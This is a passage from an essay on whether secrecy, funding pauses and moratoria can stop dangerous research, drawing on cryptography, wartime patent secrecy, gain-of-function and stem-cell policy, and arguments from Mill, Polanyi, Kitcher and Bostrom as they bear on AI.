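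GCHQ kept the idea of public-key cryptography secret, but two Americans, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, rediscovered it and published it in 1976. As far as anyone knows, it had not leaked to them. A profile on a US Defense Department website, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, dates the British methods to 1973 and notes that neither man knew of them. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reports that GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997, when it claimed to have discovered both the Diffie-Hellman method and RSA, the other leading public-key system, first. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

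The British agency therefore kept its secret for more than 20 years but lost its monopoly on the idea after about three. The Soviet Union got the bomb partly through spies, but here the secret held and the idea spread anyway. Even very good security cannot prevent independent discovery when capable people elsewhere are free to work on the problem and need little more than paper and a computer.

The US government also tried to control exports of encryption, which it had treated as a munition since the 1950s. Companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and many sold foreigners weaker versions of their products. By the early 1990s, online commerce needed strong encryption everywhere. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread over the internet, and protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts.

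In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which manufacturers would put in telephones and other devices. It would encrypt conversations strongly but let the police decode them with legal authorisation. Technology companies, scientists and civil liberties groups objected, and the administration had given up on the chip by 1996. That year the government moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to milder export rules, and in 2000 it dropped most of the remaining restrictions on retail and open-source products. Two academics, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, had also challenged the export controls in court.

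Barnett and colleagues counted only the fight of the 1990s when they wrote that this effort collapsed within five years. The controls were about 40 years old by then and had weakened the encryption that foreign customers could buy from American companies. They affected products for much longer than they kept the mathematics within the United States.

### What secrecy cost American inventors

The best measurements of how secrecy affects research come from the Second World War. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied a July 1940 law that let the US patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. Inventors could not appeal and could go to prison for disclosure. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once on 30 November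 1945.

This let Gross make two comparisons. First, among firms with at least one secrecy order, he asked whether those that had a larger share of their wartime applications made secret changed their patenting more after the war. Second, he compared secret patents from early and late in the war. An inventor who received an order early typically had to keep quiet for years, while one who applied in 1945 was soon free to talk. He didn't simply compare secret patents with public ones because officials had picked the more important inventions to keep secret. He also used other patents from the same field and year to account for changes unrelated to secrecy.

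| Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance that a firm patented in the affected field in 1946–50, if all its wartime applications there were secret rather than almost none | 27 percentage points lower |
| The same comparison for 1956–60 | 25 points lower |
| Chance that a later patent cited a secret patent from 1945 rather than 1940, for owners without wartime research contracts | 13 points higher |
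| The same citation comparison for all patents | No clear difference |

Mainly small firms and firms without government research contracts moved away from affected fields. Gross could not rule out that some kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. He thought this less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

The effect on later inventions is less certain, since it appears only among patent owners without government contracts. Contractors could ask permission to share secret work with military suppliers, which may explain why their patents show no effect. Even for the other owners' patents, most of the loss in later inventions came in the first few years, and later inventors cited patents kept secret for a long time about as often as those kept secret briefly. Secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work without making people forget the original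 ideas.

Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Roughly a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did. By 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly.

The orders largely kept the inventions out of print. Gross traced 1,143 new words from wartime patent titles through later patents and a large collection of digitised books. Words from secret patents became much more common, relative to words from other patents, only in 1945, as the secrecy ended. This is fairly convincing evidence that the public could not read about the inventions during the war, although other wartime censorship helped. It does not show whether foreign spies knew about them. The study also covers only secrecy that lasted five years at most. Gross left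 out the patents of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, most of which stayed secret for longer.

### Would secrecy work for AI?

Nuclear secrecy had three advantages, and cryptography shared only one of them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Few substitute routes to the same result | Partly: a design or measurement could save years of experiments | No: researchers found several workable methods |
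| Information that is easy to identify as sensitive | Mostly: a censor could look for weapon designs and data on fissile material | Yes: a paper on encryption is easy to recognise |
| A physical bottleneck | Yes: fissile material | No: the methods run on ordinary computers |

AI largely fails to meet the first condition. A company that does not know a rival's training method can often use another one, or make up some of the difference with more data and compute. When a rival releases a model with a new ability, everybody learns that the ability is possible, just as physicists learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. AI companies do have practical knowledge of running very large training projects that would be hard to learn from a paper, and secrecy could protect that knowledge for a while. But the people who have it can change employers, and AI methods already spread quickly.

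Identifying the dangerous information would be harder still. Even in 1940, when the worrying subject was only uranium, the Berkeley physicists published part of the route to plutonium without realising it. A method that makes AI training more efficient might improve a translation program, a medical model and a cyberweapon equally. Reviewers would have to either classify much of ordinary computer science or let most of the important results through. A narrower target would be easier to control, such as the parameters of a finished model, which a company can store as a file and guard.

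Mark and Scher think the government could still classify dangerous AI research, following the example of the Atomic Energy Act, and also license AI models. If this had effects like those Gross found, it would most hurt small companies and researchers without government contracts. Some of those researchers work on AI safety and would lose access to the results they need to study.

AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its physical bottleneck. Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. I think the comparison supports controlling chips more than it supports classifying papers, since the Livermore physicists could find the science in a library but would still have needed fissile material to build a bomb. Chips are a weaker bottleneck than fissile material, though, because companies buy them in huge numbers for ordinary business, customers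 can rent them from another country, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number needed.

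## Have scientists or governments ever stopped a line of research?

Scientists and governments have stopped particular kinds of experiment several times. Most of these halts lasted a few months or years, and the rest of the field usually carried on. Unlike secrecy, a halt keeps everyone who obeys it from getting the result. The longest-lasting halts, such as the one on cloning babies, mostly concern things that few people wanted to buy. Halts have worked much less well when scientists could get money elsewhere or a rival could continue undetected.

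### The recombinant-DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the product recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

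This moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced it with graded safety rules. The riskier an experiment looked, the more secure the laboratory had to be. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. It relaxed most of them over the following years, as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

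Nobody has shown that a civilian laboratory broke the pause, but it was easy to keep. Few laboratories had the technique, their leaders knew each other, and they expected to start again soon. They also had nothing to sell yet. Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, opened in 1976, after the pause was over. The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda, at a time when the Soviet Union was setting up a secret organisation to develop them using the new biology.

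### Gain-of-function research

Virologists call an experiment "gain-of-function" if it gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of these experiments are harmless, but a few make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts how these few became controversial. In late 2011, a US advisory board reviewed two papers in which researchers had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used in place of people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person.

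In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year. By then the US health department had drafted a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund, so the pause gave officials time to write rules. It did not affect the two experiments that had caused the alarm, because the teams had already finished them.

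The 2013 framework required, among other things, that the altered virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers this the most important condition because studying a virus that would never evolve naturally offers little protection, and such a virus can threaten people only by escaping the laboratory. He criticises the government for leaving the condition out of its 2024 policy.

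In 2014 staff at American government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses, but in October the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause cut off money for 21 studies, according to Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security. It was not always clear which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 NIH officials decided that it did not cover coronavirus experiments they were funding in Wuhan, China, and critics have disputed that decision ever since.

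NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the three-year pause with case-by-case review. In CIDRAP News' *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the ferret studies, said his team would now propose experiments that it couldn't do during the pause. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office, lists only four projects that went through this review. Two were old projects that the pause had interrupted, and their funding resumed in 2019 with some changes. In the other two, from 2019 and 2024, the reviewers refused the parts that would have enhanced a pathogen, so the permanent review system restricted those projects more than the pause had restricted the first two.

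A broader halt followed on 5 May 2025, when the White House ordered an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that officials had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect the next day. In June NIH (2025) began terminating some projects and suspending others. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and reported that an NIH official had flagged another 172. The deadline for the new policy passed, and Reason (2025) saw signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The order was aimed at pandemic viruses, but it stopped a good deal of research on the tuberculosis bacterium, which already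 infects people everywhere, and may not have stopped all of the virus research.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of producing them, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Borderline projects need approval from an independent board. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

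Privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money remains legal, and officials admitted that stopping it would need further legislation. Scientists are also still allowed to design new pathogens on a computer, unless the project involves a country or organisation that the government considers a threat.

Agencies are due to implement the policy in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken the country's defences against outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". After 14 years of argument,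 the government still hasn't found a definition that both sides expect to cover the right experiments.

### What funding limits did to stem-cell research

The best measurement of a restriction like this comes from research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can turn into any tissue in the body, but scientists obtain them by destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on stem-cell lines that already existed, but not on new ones. This was the first federal money for the field, though scientists had expected more generous terms under the previous administration.

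In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted how many later papers from the United States and abroad cited 16 founding papers on stem cells. They did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching genes off that American scientists had pioneered at about the same time and that no policy restricted. They needed the comparison because science was becoming more international anyway. For example, if American stem-cell papers had fallen by 40% relative to foreign ones while the balance in RNA interference stayed the same, they would have attributed the fall to the policy.

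American output fell 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. It was 29% below from 2004 to 2007, though in 2007 alone there was no longer a clear difference. Over the whole period the shortfall was about 35 to 40%.

The recovery came from scientists who worked around the limits. Output at the top 25 American universities was about 33% lower on average, compared with 46% elsewhere, and had almost fully recovered by the end of the period. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists had to keep donor-funded work physically separate from anything federally funded, which is partly why the recovery took a few years. Other scientists worked with foreign colleagues, and papers with both American and foreign authors fell only in 2001.

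These figures compare America with the rest of the world, so they do not show how much the policy slowed stem-cell science as a whole. The result also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues used other kinds of stem-cell research instead of RNA interference, the American decline was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They trusted this comparison less because a scientist who lost funding for human embryonic cells could easily switch to mouse cells, and the two fields would then move together.

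### Cloned babies, edited babies and mirror bacteria

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Nobody has since proved that they cloned a human being. A company founded by a religious sect claimed a cloned baby in 2002 but never offered proof. Dozens of countries forbid cloning people, although the United States has no federal law against it. Research on the earlier steps continued. In 2013 scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method.

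Cloning research went ahead without leading to the cloning of people. It is hard to say how much the laws contributed, because hardly any doctors would have a good enough reason to try it anyway. Most cloned animal embryos die, and some of the survivors are unhealthy.

There is more demand for gene-edited babies, since parents might want to spare their children a disease. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical to change an embryo's DNA, the organisers of an international summit declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. But in November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV, and a third edited child was born later.

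The editing had not worked as planned, and other scientists condemned him almost unanimously. A Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. As far as anyone knows, nobody has repeated the experiment, though American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025. Several foreign scientists had heard about He's plans beforehand and did not stop him. The public learned of the births largely because he wanted it to, and a more discreet doctor might have kept them secret for years.

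The most recent halt concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that few natural predators could digest it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to fund the work. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and did not object to making mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

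In July 2026 the U.S. Government included the creation of mirror organisms in the research it will no longer fund. This halt has advantages that the others lacked. It began well before anyone could take the dangerous step, and the people best placed to take that step proposed the halt and would give up very little money. The halt has not been tested yet, and won't be until somebody comes close to being able to make a mirror bacterium.

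### The Soviet breach of the bioweapons convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, one of Joy's precedents for relinquishment, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, along with Britain and the United States, but it ran a secret biological weapons programme throughout. Biopreparat, the civilian front for much of this work, employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus.

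In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders understood the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

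The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, so the Soviet Union could hide even a large weapons programme for nearly 20 years. Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans, who had given up their biological weapons in 1969, were also cheating. If so, the lack of inspections did harm in two ways, because it helped the Soviet Union break the treaty and kept the United States from proving that it had complied.

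### Technologies that looked too valuable to leave alone

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated whether anyone resists a technology when a lot of money is at stake. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up by resisting such technologies.

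| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who or what held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition, bans and costly safety rules in some countries |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives | Medical ethics and the boards that enforce it |

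The figures in the table are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the annual cost of resisting nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars in some cases, which is above the table's range.

Geoengineering is the closest case to a halt on research itself. The method would cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimated the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year. Scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers a year on it until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen wrote in its favour. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Opponents still prevented both of the outdoor experiments that researchers attempted between 2010 and 2023. Governments then declined to use the method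 because nobody had tested it properly. The barrier to outdoor experiments has since weakened, and in 2025 a British state funder, ARIA, backed a set of small ones.

Restraints on nuclear power took effect more slowly. Reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protest cut the number of new plants from about 1970. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn, so the technology stayed expensive, which further discouraged construction. According to AI Impacts, safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive. But norms differed between countries. Italy banned nuclear power while France built dozens of reactors.

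The challenge trials depended on ethics boards, whose members take the blame if a volunteer dies but get little credit if a vaccine arrives early. AI Impacts thinks this imbalance helps explain why regulators can withstand such large incentives. The first COVID-19 challenge trial started only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

AI Impacts has serious doubts about its own cases, mainly because it is unclear who could have captured the gains. A large country would gain perhaps $10 billion a year from geoengineering, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the estimated worldwide benefit. Pfizer would not obviously have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. The incentive in these cases may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. The argument for inevitability concerns technologies that would greatly enrich or strengthen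 whoever gets them first, so cases where people gave up a benefit that would mostly have gone to others are much weaker evidence against it.

### What the list leaves out

The table below puts the cases side by side. "Commercial incentive" means what the people under the restriction could have earned by continuing.

| Case | Who imposed the halt | How long | Commercial incentive | How detectable a breach was | Outcome |
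|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists | 7 months | Low at the time | Moderately: few laboratories, in close contact | Work resumed under safety rules |
| H5N1 transmission | Flu researchers | 1 year | Low | Moderately, for the same reason | Work resumed in some countries |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | US government | 2014–2017 | Low | Easy for grants, hard for private work | Two projects resumed in 2019 |
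| Gain-of-function order and policy | US government | Since May 2025 | Low | As above | Suspensions; scope still in dispute |
| Stem-cell funding limits | US government | 2001–2009 | Moderate | Easy for grants | US output fell, then recovered by 2007 |
| Human cloning | Many governments | Since the late 1990s | Low | Poor for embryos, better for children | No confirmed birth |
| Edited babies | Scientists and many governments | Since 2015 or earlier | Low to moderate | Poor | Three known births, then prison |
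| Mirror bacteria | Scientists, then US funders | Since 2024 | Low | Unknown | Nobody has made one |
| Soviet bioweapons | International treaty | Never took effect | None, but a military one | Very poor | Secret programme for nearly 20 years |
| Outdoor geoengineering | Scientists and campaigners | Decades | Unclear | Easy at large scale | Almost no experiments until recently |
| Nuclear power | Some governments | Decades | High | Very easy | Stopped in some countries, not others |
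| Challenge trials | Ethics boards | Since the 1970s | Unclear | Easy: regulators see the data | Rare, and late for COVID-19 |

None of the cases here is a worldwide halt to research with a strong commercial incentive. That could mean that such halts are impossible, or that hardly anyone has tried one.

Matthijs Maas has collected a much longer list, which he put at about 160 candidates, many of which still needed proper study. His Verfassungsblog essay includes Edward Teller's design for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which nobody built, as well as nuclear-powered aircraft and radiological "death dust". He also counts most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, because the states gave them up.

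Maas argues that the historical record makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they dropped, some of which left no documents. People also discount restraint by assuming in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He found a few cases where treaties, public opinion or concern about risk seems to have been the real reason for abandoning a technology.

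Other biases make restraint look more successful than it was. People who collect examples of restraint tend to include technologies that were simply bad. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to their unmanly image, for example, but their batteries were also poor. Lists of successes also miss secret breaches. The bioweapons convention might still look like a success if defectors hadn't revealed violations. Several of the halts in the table are also still in progress and could yet be broken. Even a perfect list of 160 successes would not give a success rate, because nobody has counted the failed attempts in the same way.

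### Which cases resemble AI?

The main difference between AI and the biological research placed under moratoria is that private companies pay for the leading AI work. In stem-cell research, a few rich universities used tens of millions of dollars to undo most of the effect of a federal funding limit within six years. Cutting public grants for AI would mainly hurt universities and leave the most powerful systems to the companies.

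Like AI, recombinant DNA was a general method with many good uses and a few frightening ones. Its inventors were able to agree on a pause because there were only a few dozen of them and they had no shareholders. The lasting result was a set of safety rules that let the industry grow. Similar rules may be possible for AI, but they would disappoint anyone who wants a permanent ban. Several AI companies have paused some of their own work, and they face commercial pressures that Berg and his colleagues did not.

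Nuclear power is the closest match for the physical side of AI. Both need expensive sites that are hard to hide, and a country that rejects either one may see its neighbour continue. AI Impacts points out that an inspector can soon tell when a company is building a reactor, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. For restraint between rival states, the Soviet programme is the more worrying precedent, because AI also has military value and uses equipment that serves both civilian and military purposes.

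People fear that creating either mirror bacteria or superintelligence just once, anywhere, could be enough for disaster. By contrast, AI Impacts notes that halving the number of nuclear power plants roughly halves the danger, so a partial halt still helps. The rule against gene-edited babies could survive He Jiankui's breach, which affected three children, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive even one violation. It would also have to hold against companies and states that expect to gain far more than he did.

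## Is it right to censor dangerous science?

Even where a government or a group of scientists could suppress a result, it might be wrong to do so. Scientists argued about this over the two bird-flu papers of 2011. That December, the US advisory board reviewing the papers recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the methods and the mutations, so that nobody could copy the experiments. Some virologists replied that laboratories tracking wild flu needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, the board changed its advice, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other, and the journals then published both in full.

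A US government ban on publication would have been state censorship, but the board could only advise. The journals decided whether to publish, and the scientists could also have kept their results to themselves. Who decides matters a good deal because a state can imprison people who publish, whereas a rejected author can try another journal and a scientist who keeps quiet coerces nobody. An argument against government censorship may therefore be weak when applied to a cautious editor.

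### Mill and Polanyi on free inquiry

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that whoever suppresses it assumes he cannot be wrong. He added that a false opinion often contains some truth that the accepted view lacks, and that people come to repeat even a wholly true belief without understanding it if nobody may challenge it.

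Mill was writing about opinions, whereas a censor who hides a method for making a virus spread more easily does not claim that the method is false, because it is dangerous only if it works. But Mill partly anticipated this objection. He pointed out that whether an opinion is useful is itself a matter of opinion, and needs debate as much as the opinion does. Similarly, a censor who calls a result too dangerous to publish is making a claim about its consequences while keeping the evidence from the people who could correct him.

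Mill also thought that some speech did not deserve protection. He would have let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but let the authorities punish a man who said so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. He opposed a ban on poisons, which people buy for useful purposes as well as for murder, and suggested labels and a register of buyers instead. His suggestion is quite close to the modern idea of giving the full details of dual-use research only to vetted readers.

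Most scientists share Mill's belief that open dispute improves knowledge, but hardly anyone has tested it. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* gives the example of Cope and Marsh, two American fossil hunters of the late 1800s, who damaged bones and dig sites to spite each other. Their feud also led to a surge of dinosaur discoveries.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that authorities can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but cannot shape it. He compared scientists to a group of helpers trying to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper took some of the pieces away and worked alone, few of the pieces would fit together. If a supervisor directed everybody, the group could go no faster than one person could plan. The best method is to let the helpers work in sight of each other,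 so that each sees what the others have just placed and looks for the next piece. Polanyi thought scientists coordinate in this way by reading each other's results, and that no central authority could do it for them.

Polanyi also doubted that anyone could foresee how a discovery would be used. On a BBC programme in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a practical use for relativity. The atomic bomb exploded over Hiroshima seven months later. The story supports Polanyi's point, since no censor in 1905 would have identified Einstein's paper as dangerous, but it is also rather awkward for him because the use he and Russell missed was a weapon.

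Forbidding a piece of research is easier than directing research as a whole, because it doesn't require knowing how the rest fits together. The forbidden work might still have contributed to other research. Polanyi also accepted a good deal of authority within science. He thought referees and editors had to reject work they found implausible or unimportant. His argument is mainly against outsiders steering research, and it gives little reason to object when an editor leaves a dangerous recipe out of a paper.

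### Can legislators write a sensible ban?

When American politicians tried to ban human cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, they often got the science wrong. Bills introduced in at least 26 states used at least 14 definitions of human cloning. Some of the wording would have outlawed most work with cloned cells or DNA. Bills in five states defined cloning in a way that seemed to make it a crime to have identical twins, yet did not cover the method that had produced Dolly. In 2004 a county in California passed a measure against genetically modified crops that described DNA as a protein.

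Legislators are also slow to correct a law when the science changes. In 1958, when scientists thought few substances caused cancer in animals, Congress banned any food additive that did. Researchers later found that about half of all chemicals can cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Congress did not relax the rule until 1996, and then only for pesticides.

Political bargaining can block even a ban that nearly everyone wants. Almost nobody in Congress defended cloning babies, but some members would not vote for a ban unless it also covered cloning embryos for research. The same disagreement prevented a binding treaty at the United Nations. Without a treaty, scientists can move to a country that allows the work.

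Another objection is that nobody knows beforehand what research will find. In 1889 two German scientists studying digestion removed a dog's pancreas and found that the dog developed diabetes, a finding that eventually led to insulin. Banning risky research can also keep scientists from finding a defence against the same risk. For example, they often need to study a pathogen to make a vaccine.

Unexpected results can be dangerous too. In 2001 Australian scientists who wanted to make mice infertile to control pests altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed even some vaccinated mice. Other researchers feared that somebody could do the same to smallpox. Legislators could not have banned the experiment for a result that even the scientists did not expect, but the journal could still have decided whether to publish it. The unpredictability of research is therefore a much better argument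 against banning experiments than against reviewing finished papers, although reviewers still have to guess what readers will do with them.

These faults are reasons to pass narrow laws that name a specific danger and expire unless legislators renew them, rather than to have no law at all.

### Harm to people who never agreed to it

Volunteers in a drug trial have to agree to the risks, but people who catch a virus that escapes from a laboratory, or who live in a city that a terrorist attacks with a published method, never agreed to theirs. Freedom of inquiry does not obviously entitle scientists to risk other people's lives, even if it may entitle them to risk their own. The philosopher Hans Jonas went further in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), arguing that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

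Consent alone cannot settle whether to forbid dangerous research, because a ban can also harm people who never agreed to it, such as patients who die of a disease the research would have cured. Since nobody can ask everyone affected, an elected government has to stand in for them, which is a reason to let public bodies decide rather than scientists. The two kinds of loss differ when the danger is extinction, because a delayed cure can still help later patients, while extinction would leave no one to help.

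Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that free inquiry is not an absolute right. He agreed with Mill that freedom is valuable because people need it to choose and pursue their own way of life, but argued that this does not justify research that badly damages other people's chances of doing so. His example was research into whether a disadvantaged group has less natural ability than others. He argued that where prejudice is common, the public will exaggerate evidence for the group's inferiority and discount evidence against it. The group stands to lose a great deal if the research seems to confirm the prejudice and to gain very little if it does not, so the expected effect is harmful even if the researchers are honest.

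Kitcher nevertheless opposed a legal ban, because he expected people to take it as a sign that the authorities were hiding the truth. He wanted researchers to accept a moral duty to leave such questions alone. His argument depends on predicting how the public will react, which scientists may not be good at. It also applies only loosely to weapons, since one skilled reader can misuse published instructions whatever the public believes. But his general point still applies. If freedom of research is valuable because it serves people's interests, more important interests can sometimes override it.

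### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it. It distinguished several kinds, including data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous without the details because a capable reader can work them out. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that are already public. Somebody who wants to do harm has many options, and an expert who publicly warns about the worst of them makes it easier to choose one.

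These distinctions help explain why the advisory board's first plan for the bird-flu papers was weak. Removing the methods would have dealt with a data hazard. But one of the lead researchers had described his result at a conference in September 2011, so the idea that H5N1 could be made to spread through the air between mammals was already public, and the dispute over the papers then made it famous.

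Attempts to suppress information often draw attention to it. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a retired British intelligence officer's memoir that he considers rather dull. It became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An enemy who notices an attempt to hide an idea may also conclude that the idea is valuable.

Bostrom thought the best response to dangerous knowledge was often to do nothing rather than censor it, because information can do far more good than harm. Where action was needed, a funder could put less money into certain research. When the danger comes from partial information, publishing more may help.

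He left open two opposite policies. The first is to stop assuming that all knowledge deserves promotion and to let outsiders help decide which fields to advance, since scholars are biased in favour of their own. The second is to keep inquiry almost entirely free, because a habit of telling the truth is fragile and each convenient exception weakens it.

Bostrom also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He cited the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that people with access to secrets get much of their power from it, and so tend to see publication as a threat to national security. A government office that could classify AI research would be in the same position. It could use the methods it hid, and outsiders could not check whether they were really dangerous. Openness does not always spread power, though, because only rich companies can afford to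 use some published AI methods.

### When does publication help attackers most?

People who find a security flaw in software usually tell the maker before the public. When OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019, both the company and its critics drew on this practice. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that the lessons of software security apply to AI, and explained what determines whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders.

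Publication helps attackers only if they would not otherwise have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from each other. Researchers often add that another team will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately excluded this consideration. They thought a researcher should ask which decision the whole field ought to make, because otherwise every team can excuse itself by pointing to the others. That is sensible as a general policy, but a team protects nobody by withholding a result that a rival has already published.

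Attackers must also notice a paper, understand it and be able to use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are only the start of an expensive project. Defensive research can also help attackers, since the design of a detector may show how to evade it.

Readers gain most from published research when they can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. An original idea mainly helps skilled teams that might not have thought of it. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could write their own from the paper. A model's trained parameters are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train one.

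Defenders also gain only from knowledge they lacked and can use. A warning about one weakness among thousands helps them far more than a warning about an obvious misuse. Somebody must then have the time and money to look for a solution, an effective solution must exist, and people must be able to spread it at a reasonable cost. The table applies these last two conditions to four of their examples.

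| Published knowledge | Is there a good defence? | How easily can it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a computer program | Usually, and often within weeks | Very easily, through automatic updates |
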